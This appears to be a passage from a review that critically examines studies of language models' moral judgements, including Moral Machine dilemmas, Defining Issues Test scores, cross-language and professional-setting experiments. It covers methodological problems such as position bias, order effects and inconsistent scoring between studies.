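The most detailed evidence comes from a test of moral choices, not a stage test. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeats an experiment in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave models dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine. In each dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car fail, and the model chooses the better of two possible outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". The outcomes differ in up to nine respects, including how many die, how old they are, whether they are people or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto concluded that most models, like most people, would save humans before pets and larger groups before smaller ones. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) later extended the experiment to 52 models.

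Oh and Demberg began with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and 50,000 scenarios. They got almost exactly Takemoto's results when they used his wording. Then they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now either gave no valid answer or almost always chose (B), and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always chooses (B) should appear to have no preferences, but it appeared to have them because Takemoto's program had not balanced the order of the options. Saving the larger group was the first option about three times out of four, and so was saving pets, older people or men. A model that always picked the second option would therefore seem to favour small groups, humans and the young, and one that always picked the first would seem to favour the reverse.

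Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios without this flaw and gave them to eight models. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, showed clearer preferences, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

They then gave four open models each balanced scenario in 16 formats. Some formats swapped the labels or the order of the two cases. Others added separators between sections, ended the instruction with a question mark, or asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". The table shows the share of answers that changed from the original format, and the share of scenarios in which all 16 answers agreed.

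| Model | Changed with (A)/(B) labels | Changed when the cases swapped places | Same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

A model that guessed at random would change about 50% of its answers when the cases swapped places. Mistral changed 78%, as one would expect if it often chose by position.

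The last column makes the models look less consistent than they are. A model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time in each format would give the same answer in all 16 only about 19% of the time (0.9^16). The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, which adds some randomness to every answer, and their table has no row for repeating the original prompt unchanged. Some of the changes attributed to format may therefore be random variation, though randomness alone would not make Llama 2 switch almost entirely to (B).

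To check whether the models had simply failed to follow the instructions, Oh and Demberg wrote easy cases in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 99% correct with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. Llama 2 7B fell from 90% to 51%, about chance level, with the same change of labels. The larger model could evidently handle the task, so a failure to follow instructions doesn't explain why its answers changed in the dilemmas.

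In many of these scenarios, the models may have had no preference strong enough to outweigh a change of format. Oh and Demberg's results support this narrower claim better than their own explanation, which is that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans before pets, where the moral difference is large. A person who thought a fit stranger and an unfit one had an equal claim to be saved might also choose differently on different days, and the test offered no way to say that the options were equal.

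Llama 2 13B said it could not choose in most scenarios. Oh and Demberg think models should ideally respond this way to hard dilemmas, but they had to leave this model out because the method counts a refusal as an invalid answer.

They recommend that researchers balance every feature of a scenario across positions and labels, as psychologists do with human participants, test many formats, and report how much the results vary. The published work with the Defining Issues Test (DIT) does not fully meet this standard. Tanmay and colleagues varied the order of the items and verdicts in their 48 versions of each dilemma, but not the labels or wording. Han and Chua repeated the same prompts ten times.

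### What averaging does to a score

Averaging a DIT score over many item orders removes the effect of any particular order. Suppose a model always ranks the items in positions 1 to 4 as the most important, whatever they contain. On a dilemma with three post-conventional items, its P-score is 90 if those items come first and 0 if they come last. Averaged over every possible order, its score is 25, the same as for random ranking, which correctly shows that the model ignores what the items say.

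But models that behave very differently can have the same respectable average. Suppose a second model ranks by content in a third of the versions, where it scores 70, and by position in the rest, where it averages 25. Its overall score is (70 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 40. A third model scores 40 on every version. Someone who gave the second model only one version of the dilemma could get almost any score. Researchers have to look at the spread of scores across versions to tell the two models apart.

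Tanmay and colleagues used eight orders of the 12 items, so no item could appear in all 12 positions, and some position bias may remain in their averages. Twelve orders would be enough to put each item in each position once, if each new order moved every item along one place.

### Whether models rank moral values coherently

Anyone who completes the DIT's ranking task produces a list of four items, even if they have no settled order of importance. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order by offering models two options at a time.

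Researchers tested whether models' judgments are transitive. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. If it instead judges C worse than A, no ranking can represent all three choices, even though the model could give a sensible reason for each.

The researchers wrote one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restriction of freedom, and violation of something sacred. They presented all 21 possible pairs, at six levels of severity and in both orders, to GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and asked which situation in each pair was morally worse. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to "1" and to "2" as the start of its reply, rather than collecting answers. This produced 60 complete sets of 21 choices,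 which the researchers checked against three standards.

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | Every pair goes the way of a single ranking with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly followed | The same, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

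The third standard allows a model to switch between several rankings, but it still rules out some patterns of judgment. If a model always judges A worse than B and always judges B worse than C, every ranking it uses must rate A worse than C. The model must then always judge A worse than C, and it would fail the standard if it did so only 50% of the time.

The models' choices clearly have some structure, because 36 of the 60 sets produced a consistent ranking, far more than chance would. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts, since just 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible sets of choices contain no circle. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 consistent rankings.

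Much of the structure depends on which situation comes first. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other, and most of the other values also moved to the opposite end of the ranking. A model that chose mainly by position would behave like this, since reversing every pair would reverse its ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model. It met the loose standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the firm standard in 6, and its result was the same in both orders at three of the six severity levels.

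Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all levels and both orders, as researchers commonly do. The averages gave four of the five models a coherent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

An invented example with three options shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability of judging the first option in a pair to be worse.

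| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 60% | 40% | A circle |
| Second order | 40% | 60% | 90% | B, A, C |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 65% | A, B, C |

Wasson and colleagues call the average ranking an illusion. This criticism is fair if someone uses the ranking to predict what the model will choose in a particular case. But averaging over both orders is also a reasonable way to cancel position bias, and the six levels of severity used different stories, which might justify different rankings. With seven values to rank, a set counts as a mismatch even if only two neighbouring values swap places.

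The agreement with people is also doubtful because human raters had judged the examples of physical harm more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level. The models may therefore have responded to how bad each example was, not to the kind of wrong it represented.

All five models also ran with their reasoning switched off, because the method uses the first piece of the reply. It is unknown whether reasoning first would make their choices more coherent. The study could not include Claude, which does not provide the probabilities the method needs.

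Some of this disorder can leave a DIT score unchanged. For example, two post-conventional items can swap places without affecting the P-score. The order effects are more worrying because they can decide whether a post-conventional item reaches the top four. People's moral judgements also shift with order and wording. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the effects are larger in models, although Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) concluded in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models' biases are stronger than people's.

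### Two scores for ChatGPT-4o

Two studies gave the DIT-2 to a chatbot with the same name and got different results.

| ChatGPT-4o | P-score | N2 score |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* (2025 preprint) | 44 | 55.07 |
| Han and Chua (2026), average of ten runs | 59.40 | 57.94 |

By the 1990 norms that Tanmay and colleagues used, a P-score of 44 is college level and 59.4 is graduate level. This 15.4-point gap is also much larger than the 6.2 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the four chatbots that Han and Chua compared.

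*Chance.* The preprint's scores probably come from one run per model, because all seven P-scores are even whole numbers. A single run always gives an even number, since the five stories of the DIT-2 have 50 ranking points in total and each point is worth 2 on the percentage scale. Averages of several runs would be unlikely to all be even. But chance variation in a single run is not enough to explain the gap. Han and Chua's ten runs had a standard deviation of 2.88, and a score of 44 is more than five standard deviations below their average.

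Companies update chatbots without renaming them. Han and Chua did all their testing within one week to limit the effect of such updates. The preprint's abstract gives no test date, so the two studies may have tested different versions of ChatGPT-4o.

Han and Chua split each story into three prompts, one for the verdict, one for the ratings and one for the ranking. They do not give the exact wording, the temperature or the order of the items. The preprint's abstract describes its assessment protocols only as standardised. A different order of items could change the ranking a good deal if ChatGPT-4o ranks partly by position.

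Han and Chua may have scored the test differently, leaving out points for its meaningless items and rescaling the rest, which would raise a P-score. But raising it from 44 to 59.4 this way would require about 13 of the 50 points to have gone to meaningless items, and the scorer should discard any form with more than 10 such points.

The two N2 scores differ by less than 3 points. N2 also uses the ratings of the items, so ChatGPT-4o may have rated the items similarly in both studies but chosen a different top four. Han and Chua's runs fit this explanation, since the P-score varied about twice as much as N2 relative to their averages. If this explanation is right, N2 is the safer index for comparing models. Neither study's published material is enough to confirm it, so someone would have to repeat the test with the same version, prompts and item order.

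Until then, comparing models across studies is unreliable. The preprint gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a P-score of 72, well above the 63.0 and 57.6 that Han and Chua found for the newer Claude 4 and Claude 4.1. This could be a real decline, or the difference may come from how the two studies were run.

### The same dilemmas in six languages

Translating a test changes every word but is meant to preserve the meaning. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, translated the nine dilemmas used by Tanmay and colleagues and gave them to three models from 2023. They used Google's translation service in both directions, and native speakers of the five new languages checked the translated dilemmas and corrected only a word or two in each. They kept the same 48 orderings as before. The models are several generations old, so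 the scores are mainly of historical interest.

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.68 | 48.09 | 48.90 |
| Spanish | 54.12 | 51.18 | 40.72 |
| Russian | 53.27 | 42.27 | 40.62 |
| Chinese | 49.44 | 45.26 | 36.24 |
| Swahili | 47.43 | 39.12 | 30.25 |
| Hindi | 42.39 | 25.63 | not tested |

Random ranking would average 30.56, so Llama2-Chat was at chance in Swahili. ChatGPT's average for Hindi is slightly too low, because the model gave no usable answers to the Prisoner dilemma and the average appears to count the missing score as zero. Over the other eight dilemmas, ChatGPT averaged 28.8, compared with 31.25 for random ranking, so it was still no better than chance.

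Khandelwal and colleagues think the models had seen too little text in Hindi and Swahili to reason well in those languages. Llama2-Chat sometimes replied in English to prompts in Swahili and even Chinese. GPT-4 did better, scoring only 2 points lower in Swahili than in Chinese.

When the language changed from English, GPT-4's scores fell mainly on the five dilemmas from the original DIT, a pattern the paper does not discuss. Its average on those five fell by 6 to 20 points, depending on the language. On the four dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues wrote, its average changed by less than 5 points in every language and rose slightly in three of the five languages. Its score on the Heinz dilemma fell from 64 in English to 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi. GPT-4 may have learned good answers to the famous dilemmas from English textbooks, which would support the suspicion that test material in the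 training data raises scores. But ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat do not show the same pattern, and the older stories may be harder to translate.

The verdicts also changed with language, most of all in Russian. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that the models had absorbed the values of the societies that speak each language, since surveys place Russia's values further from those of English-speaking countries than Spain's or China's. But the Russian and Chinese verdicts also differed a good deal, although the same surveys place those two countries close together. They suggest that models may lean towards the values in one half of the surveys' map, which contains China, Spain and the English-speaking countries but not Russia, or that the difference may come from these particular dilemmas.

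It is debatable whether language counts as mere presentation. In experiments, people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one, apparently because a foreign language stirs less emotion. Few would conclude from this that bilingual people cannot reason about morality. A language can also be a clue to where a user lives and which customs apply there, so a model whose answers change with the language might be responding to something relevant.

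That defence justifies a change of verdict better than it justifies a fall to chance. A Hindi speaker who put duty or family first would get a low P-score by consistently preferring other items. ChatGPT's low score in Hindi may only mean that it did not understand the items.

### Prompts that ask for a particular stage

Some prompt changes are meant to alter the answer. In *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, Kim, Hong and Kim (2026) wrote prompts to make models respond in line with particular Kohlberg stages and used the DIT to verify that they did. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The prompts changed both the models' answers and their internal activity patterns. Prompts for higher stages tended to produce more reflective problem-solving, often with better results.

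This seems to conflict with Kasat and colleagues, who found no significant difference in stage between their three styles of prompt. But they never asked for a lower stage, and most answers to their plain prompt were probably already at Stage 5 or above. Together, the two studies suggest that a model has a fairly steady default stage that a direct instruction can override.

A stage score therefore describes what a model does under a particular prompt, which may not be the limit of what it can do. This is a bigger problem for claims about a model's stage of development than for descriptions of its behavior. Kohlberg thought that people at Stage 4 had not yet developed Stage 5 reasoning, but a model that reasons at Stage 4 under one instruction may reason at Stage 5 under another. Companies also add instructions to the chatbots they build, so a score from a prompt without them may not apply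 to the product people use.

The result from Kim and colleagues gives the DIT some support, because a test that registers a deliberate change in the kind of reasoning is measuring something about that reasoning. But a model told to value law and order could pass this check by matching words, picking out the DIT items that mention laws. New dilemmas whose items avoid the vocabulary of the instructions would make that harder.

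## Do judgements differ between professional and everyday situations?

Moving a dilemma from an everyday setting to a professional one changes its facts, which relabelling the two options does not do. A lawyer, for example, has duties that a friend does not. A model that judges the two situations differently may therefore be inconsistent, or it may be responding to a morally relevant difference.

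People ask chatbots about quarrels with their flatmates, and they also use them in hospitals and schools. A model's score on the Heinz dilemma is useful in these settings only if it predicts the model's moral reasoning there. The nine dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues used include some workplace stories, such as Timmy's choice between a wedding and an urgent bug, but these differ from the other stories in many ways besides setting.

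### How people reason at work

In 1990, Weber reported that managers reasoned at a lower stage about a business dilemma than about one outside business. The next year, in *Adapting Kohlberg to Enhance the Assessment of Managers’ Moral Reasoning*, he changed Kohlberg's interview to suit business managers (Weber, 1991). He mixed familiar and unfamiliar dilemmas, added follow-up questions about the values of the manager's organisation, allowed written as well as spoken answers, and simplified the scoring.

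A 1992 experiment by psychologists in Canada found the same difference. They gave 40 people two business dilemmas and two of Kohlberg's own. Half addressed their answers to a business audience and half to philosophers. People reasoned at a significantly higher stage about Kohlberg's dilemmas than about the business ones.

People addressing a business audience tended to discuss one of the business stories in terms of business norms, while those addressing philosophers treated it as a philosophical problem. Everyone gave low-stage answers to the other business story. With only two business stories, it is hard to tell how much of the overall gap comes from business in general and how much from that second story.

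The psychologists also found that people who made more selfish choices in the business dilemmas reasoned at lower stages about those dilemmas. Their stage on Kohlberg's dilemmas was not significantly related to how selfish these choices were. If language models behave similarly, a high score on the Heinz dilemma is a poor guide to how a model would advise a company.

Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton argued in a 2005 critique of Kohlberg that his model does not explain everyday moral decisions well. In their view, people make moral judgements for practical purposes, chiefly to maintain forms of cooperation that benefit them, so their reasoning changes with the purpose. A defender of Kohlberg can reply that his dilemmas measure the best reasoning a person is capable of, and that people often use less than their best at work. If so, the score is an upper limit, and predicting what a person will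 do at work requires a different test.

The tax profession allows a closer comparison, because researchers wrote a tax version of the Defining Issues Test (DIT) to use alongside the original. *An empirical analysis of the ethical reasoning of tax practitioners* reports that practitioners generally reasoned at lower levels about tax than about the social dilemmas in the original. The study also found that the profession does not especially attract people who reason at any particular level.

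Scores on the social dilemmas did not differ significantly between tax advisers in private practice, officials who collect tax and a control group of people who did not specialise in tax, but the private advisers scored lower on the tax dilemmas. The control group helps to rule out the possibility that tax dilemmas are harder or that their items make high scores less likely. Something about private tax work therefore seems to affect how advisers reason about it. They may be thinking of their clients' interests, or believe that an adviser's job ends with what the law allows.

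### Why a role can change the right answer

A lower stage of moral reasoning at work is not necessarily a moral failing. People expect a judge to apply a law she dislikes, and a doctor to keep a secret that a neighbour might reasonably pass on. There is a good moral argument for these duties, because people rely on them when they go to court or describe their symptoms.

On the DIT, professionals get no credit for ranking the duties of their role first, just as the neighbour who reports the escaped prisoner gets none for acting out of respect for the law. In Kohlberg's interview, however, a doctor could explain that confidentiality protects every patient's right to treatment, and a rater could place that answer at Stage 5.

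People can also use their roles as excuses. An accountant who helps to hide a company's losses may say that he was only following his employer's instructions. An appeal to a role is a justification rather than an excuse when the people affected by the role's rules could accept the reasons for them, and the rules still serve their purpose in the case at hand. A test of professional reasoning has to distinguish justifications like the conscientious doctor's from excuses like the accountant's.

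### Testing judgement within one profession

The Intermediate Concepts Measure (ICM) tests reasoning about moral concepts such as honesty and courage in daily life, or confidentiality and informed consent in the professions. Muriel Bebeau and Stephen Thoma, two of Rest's collaborators, described the approach in 1999. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the Intermediate Concepts Measures (ICM)* places these concepts between the broad schemas that the DIT measures and the specific rules of a professional code. There are versions for dentists, army officers and adolescents, and the centre offers to help others, such as law schools, write their own.

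The respondent reads a story, rates lists of possible actions and reasons, and then picks the best and worst of each. A panel of experts has already classified the options as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. The score rises when the respondent picks acceptable options as best and unacceptable ones as worst. A score close to 1 means close agreement with the panel.

In an invented example, a head teacher hears a rumour that a popular colleague has been raising pupils' marks. The panel might accept "check the records and speak to the colleague" and reject "wait until a parent complains". A respondent who rates the first action best and the second worst agrees with the panel on both. Someone who wants to wait because the colleague is a friend loses credit for the action and probably for the reason.

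Unlike the DIT, the ICM scores what people would do as well as why. This brings the test closer to professional practice, but it makes the score depend on the panel of experts. If people in a profession tend to overlook a problem, the experts may overlook it too, and a respondent who sees it will score lower for disagreeing with them.

### Seven chatbots on a general and a professional test

*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* compared seven chatbots on the DIT-2 and on a version of the ICM for educational leaders, such as head teachers.

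| Chatbot | P-score (DIT-2) | N2 (DIT-2) | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.10 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.31 | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 58 | 52.11 | 0.86 |
| Grok Premium Plus | 48 | 47.98 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44 | 55.07 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44 | 46.53 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.20 | 0.32 |

Claude scored highest on the DIT-2 and Gemini Advanced on the ICM, while ChatGPT-3.5 scored lowest on both. The DIT-2 P-score and the ICM score have a correlation of about 0.89, which might suggest that chatbots better at general moral reasoning are also better at professional moral reasoning.

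Much of this agreement comes from ChatGPT-3.5, which scores far below the others on both tests. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.64. With only six chatbots left, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. ChatGPT-3.5's P-score of 18 is surprisingly low, since both versions of ChatGPT in the 2023 study averaged above 50 on eight dilemmas. It may have had trouble following the instructions, as GPT-3 did in that study.

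Grok's P-score is 4 points higher than those of ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o, but its ICM score is 0.17 lower. It seems to do better than they do at one kind of reasoning and worse at the other, which is plausible, since a chatbot could well prefer admirable principles and still misjudge what a head teacher should do. However, a single item moving up two places in the ranking could account for the 4 points. The ICM gap looks larger, but if each chatbot took the test only once, as seems likely from the P-scores, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

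Even with a larger sample, comparing the two scores would not show whether Claude reasons worse about schools than about society, because the tests differ in more than their setting. The DIT-2 gives credit for preferring post-conventional considerations, and the ICM gives credit for agreeing with experts. The P-score of 72 and the ICM score of 0.86 are on unrelated scales.

If the same group of head teachers took both tests, researchers could see where each chatbot ranked among them on each one. A chatbot that outscored 90% of the head teachers on the DIT-2 but only 40% on the ICM would have a specific weakness in professional judgement, or at least in agreeing with the profession's experts.

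### Models in the role of a teacher

In *EMNLP* (Educator-role Moral and Normative LLMs Profiling), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also studied schools, but they had the models play a teacher. They told 14 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, to respond as they would in real life to 88 dilemmas set in primary schools, secondary schools and universities. The researchers wrote initial examples, used a language model to produce more, and had experts review them.

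Nine human experts then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's three levels by majority vote. A model's score is the average level of its answers. If 40% of its answers are conventional (level 2) and 60% are post-conventional (level 3), it scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. The table shows the average score of all 14 models for each kind of conflict.

| Conflict | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
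| A family's wishes against educational standards | 2.54 | 2.83 |
| Fair distribution against school standards | 2.51 | 2.84 |
| Loyalty to colleagues against school norms | 2.46 | 2.70 |
| A caring approach against a formal one | 2.41 | 2.80 |
| Confidentiality against school rules | 2.39 | 2.75 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are strong at abstract moral reasoning but struggle with emotionally complex situations. They base this on the models' lower scores for conflicts about care and confidentiality. But in English, scores for the best and worst kinds of conflict differ by only about 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 3. The pattern of the scores implies that just 12 of the 88 dilemmas concern confidentiality, so moving one answer up a level raises a model's score on those dilemmas by 0.08.

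Which conflicts count as emotional is also debatable. A dispute with a pupil's family can be as upsetting as any other, but in English the models scored highest on dilemmas about such disputes. In Chinese, they scored almost as well on care as on fair distribution, and worst on loyalty to colleagues.

Models may score lower on the confidentiality dilemmas because rules matter more in them. Suppose a pupil tells a teacher in confidence that someone at home is hurting her. Many schools require the teacher to report this, and the teacher is right to do so. But if the teacher justifies the decision by citing the rule, an expert would probably class the answer as conventional. A model that gave this answer could lose points even if it understood everyone's feelings.

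The language of the test affected scores far more than the kind of conflict did. Five models, all from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored about 2.0 in English, meaning the experts placed nearly all their answers at the conventional level. In Chinese, they scored between 2.84 and 2.93. The other nine models' scores differed by 0.13 or less between the two languages.

Jiang and colleagues attribute such changes to the cultural and ethical norms in the training data. This is possible, but it does not explain why Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.74 in English when the larger and smaller Qwen2.5 models both scored 1.99. The data may also contain an error, because Qwen3-235B with its reasoning switched off has identical scores in English and Chinese for all five kinds of conflict, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

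The study compares the models with human teachers only on personality. One hundred working teachers filled in two personality questionnaires, and on one of them the models scored lower than the teachers on emotionality and higher on honesty and humility. The study reports no teachers' answers to the 88 dilemmas, so it cannot show whether a score of 2.4 on confidentiality is low for a teacher. The models answered every dilemma in the role of a teacher, and all the dilemmas were about education, so the results do not separate the effect of the role from the effect of the setting, or compare either with everyday life.

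### From blame to a decision about treatment

In medicine, a judgement about someone's conduct can affect whether that person gets treatment. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested whether models link the two as people do. They gave 12 models stories that psychologists had previously given to people. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

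In each story, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful habits. Patient B drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or ate badly, which may have contributed to the disease. In one set of stories, Patient A gets the kidney because of Patient B's behaviour. Respondents then rate whether Patient B is responsible for the behaviour, for the disease and for being denied the kidney.

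People rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. Models using extended reasoning were also close to people on the other two questions, which covered responsibility for the disease and for being denied the kidney. Models without extended reasoning held Patient B less responsible, especially for being denied the kidney. Both people and models were more lenient when Patient B had given up the habit after the diagnosis, mainly on the disease and kidney questions.

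In another set of stories, respondents decided who should get the kidney. Of the human participants, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest left it to chance. Models chose Patient A much less often, 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without. Most model configurations left the decision to chance in nearly every response.

There were exceptions. Llama-4-Scout almost always chose Patient A and never left the decision to chance. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern overall, but it gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time. The models often repeated their answers across the ten sessions in each condition, so their percentages mostly reflect how many configurations favour each answer and are not comparable to shares of a population.

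The models' answers in the kidney case are consistent with each other, whereas OLMo-3 acted against its own verdicts in Reblitz-Richardson's study. The models rated it unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. Their written reasoning usually acknowledged that Patient B was responsible but gave priority to fairness or equal treatment. Someone can consistently think that smokers are responsible for smoking and that hospitals should not punish them for it.

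Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that behaviour should count, and they do not claim that the human answer is right. Many medical ethicists think past behaviour should matter only if it affects how well the treatment will work, so the models may be closer to textbook medical ethics than the public is. The same could be true of how the models respond to ignorance. They held Patient B much less responsible if he had no access to information about the risks, while people's ratings hardly changed. Among models without reasoning, the share choosing Patient A fell from 37.4% when Patient B knew the risks to 12.6% when he had no way of knowing.

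The study has no stories from outside medicine, so its results can't show that models apply professional standards when a story takes place in a hospital. Hosseini and colleagues also tested lung cancer treatment and hip replacement, and random choice was again the most common answer. A fairer test of the setting would keep the story's structure but move it outside medicine. For example, two flooded households might need the village's only pump, after one had ignored advice to clear its drains.

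The researchers also had the models respond as study participants, not as doctors, so that their answers could be compared with those of the people in the original research. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a clinician who sees a model agree that a patient is responsible may wrongly expect its recommendation to reflect that judgement. The worry is reasonable, but they did not test a model advising a clinician, which might answer differently.

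### Everyday conflicts from Reddit

Of these studies, the largest on everyday life is *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, by Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen (2025). They asked seven models to assign blame and explain their verdicts in more than 10,000 conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask others who was to blame. Typical posts concern weddings, money, housework and relatives.

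Each model was fairly consistent when it judged the same conflict again, but the models often disagreed with one another and with the Reddit users. The models also used different moral principles to explain their judgements. These models are now old, so their verdicts matter less than this pattern. A model's moral judgements can be stable yet differ from those of other models, and averaging across models would hide this.

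A model that disagrees with the forum's users is not necessarily wrong, because those users hear only one side of the story and may not represent the public.

The models in the kidney study agreed with each other much more than those in the Reddit study. Differences between the tasks could explain this, even if models share no more norms about professional situations than about private life. In the kidney stories, a model could leave the decision to chance, whereas in the Reddit study it was asked to assign blame. The kidney stories were also short and tidy, while people on Reddit describe their conflicts in their own words and include whatever they think will help their case.

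### Setting, role and test

These studies differ in where the dilemma takes place, whom the model is supposed to be, and what the researchers scored.

| Study | Setting | The model's role | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* | Public life and schools | Test respondent | Preferred reasons on one test, agreement with experts on the other |
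| Jiang and colleagues | Schools and universities | Teacher | Level of the reasons |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Hospitals | Study participant | Ratings of responsibility and choice of patient |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Private life | Judge of a stranger's conflict | Blame and explanations |

Any two rows differ in several ways. If a model did well on Reddit and badly as a teacher, the cause could be the school setting, the instruction to play a teacher or the way the researchers graded its answers.

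The setting of a dilemma and the role a model plays are easy to confuse because they usually go together. But a model can judge a lawyer's conduct without playing a lawyer, and it can play a lawyer while judging a quarrel between friends. The Canadian experiment with business dilemmas separated two similar factors in people, the kind of dilemma and the audience, by testing both kinds of dilemma with both audiences. The audience mattered for one of the business stories, so a model's role may also matter in some settings and not in others.

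### One confidence in two settings

An invented example shows how to separate these effects. Tom tells Priya in confidence that he backed into a parked car and drove off. The owner has blamed a neighbour, who is about to pay £2,000 for the repair. Tom refuses to own up. Should Priya tell the neighbour?

In one version, Priya is Tom's friend. In the other, she is his lawyer and he has come to her for advice about the accident. The damage, the cost, Tom's refusal and the harm to the neighbour are the same in both.

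The right answer may well differ between the friend and the lawyer. The friend has made a promise, but many people would think the neighbour's loss outweighs it. A lawyer generally may not reveal a client's past wrongdoing without the client's consent, although the rules often make exceptions, for example to prevent serious injury. If lawyers could reveal such things whenever it seemed fair, people would be afraid to tell them the truth and could not get proper advice. A model's answers are therefore consistent if they favour the friend speaking up and the lawyer staying silent.

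Researchers would give both versions to the same model, once with no role and once with the instruction to answer as a lawyer. They would use the same 12 considerations each time and score the rankings in the same way. Suppose these are the average P-scores, which are also invented:

| | No role | Told to answer as a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Priya is Tom's friend | 60 | 56 |
| Priya is Tom's lawyer | 46 | 36 |

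In the table, the setting alone lowers the score by 14 points (60 − 46) and the role alone by 4 (60 − 56). Together they lower it by 24, so the remaining 6 points appear only when the model is playing a lawyer and judging a lawyer's case. A study that compared only the top left and bottom right scores would find the 24-point drop and might attribute all of it to "professional situations".

The drop would still not show that the model reasons worse about law. The model might have ranked the duty of confidentiality higher because that duty is stronger for a lawyer. Researchers would also have to record the verdicts and ask the model why lawyers should keep secrets. An answer that cites only the rule would suggest Stage 4 reasoning, while one that explains how the rule protects everyone's access to legal advice would suggest Stage 5. Researchers would also need many such pairs, since any one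 story could have peculiarities that affect the result.

No published study appears to have used this matched design with language models. Among studies of people, the tax research comes closest because it gave the same respondents two tests in the same format, but its tax dilemmas and social dilemmas were based on different stories.

A third version of Priya's story would help to show whether a model's judgement depends on the duty or only on the word "lawyer". Here Priya is a lawyer, but Tom is just her friend, and he tells her about the car at a barbecue without asking for legal advice. She owes him only what any friend would, so if the model's judgement depends on the duty, it should match its judgement of the version about two friends.

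## Which details of a situation move a model's judgement?

A scenario in which Priya, a lawyer, advises a client differs in one morally relevant fact from one in which she chats at a barbecue. Researchers have built similar pairs that instead vary what an action would achieve, how vividly a story describes suffering, or how close the people in it are to each other. Haas and colleagues recommended this kind of test.

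### One dilemma in four versions

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a collection of such stories called Contextual MoralChoice. They began with 680 dilemmas that another group published in 2023. Each dilemma tests one of ten moral rules, such as "do not kill" or "do not break your promises". They kept the 544 dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two possible actions broke the rule.

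GPT-4o then wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They left out variants that made no sense, such as a change of relationship in a story with only one person. The final collection has 302 dilemmas, with 269 variants about consequences, 138 about emotion and 178 about relationships. The table shows how one dilemma changes.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
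| Base | A criminal gang is holding a group of hostages at an unknown location, and killing its leader is the only way to save them |
| Consequences | Adds that the killing "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" |
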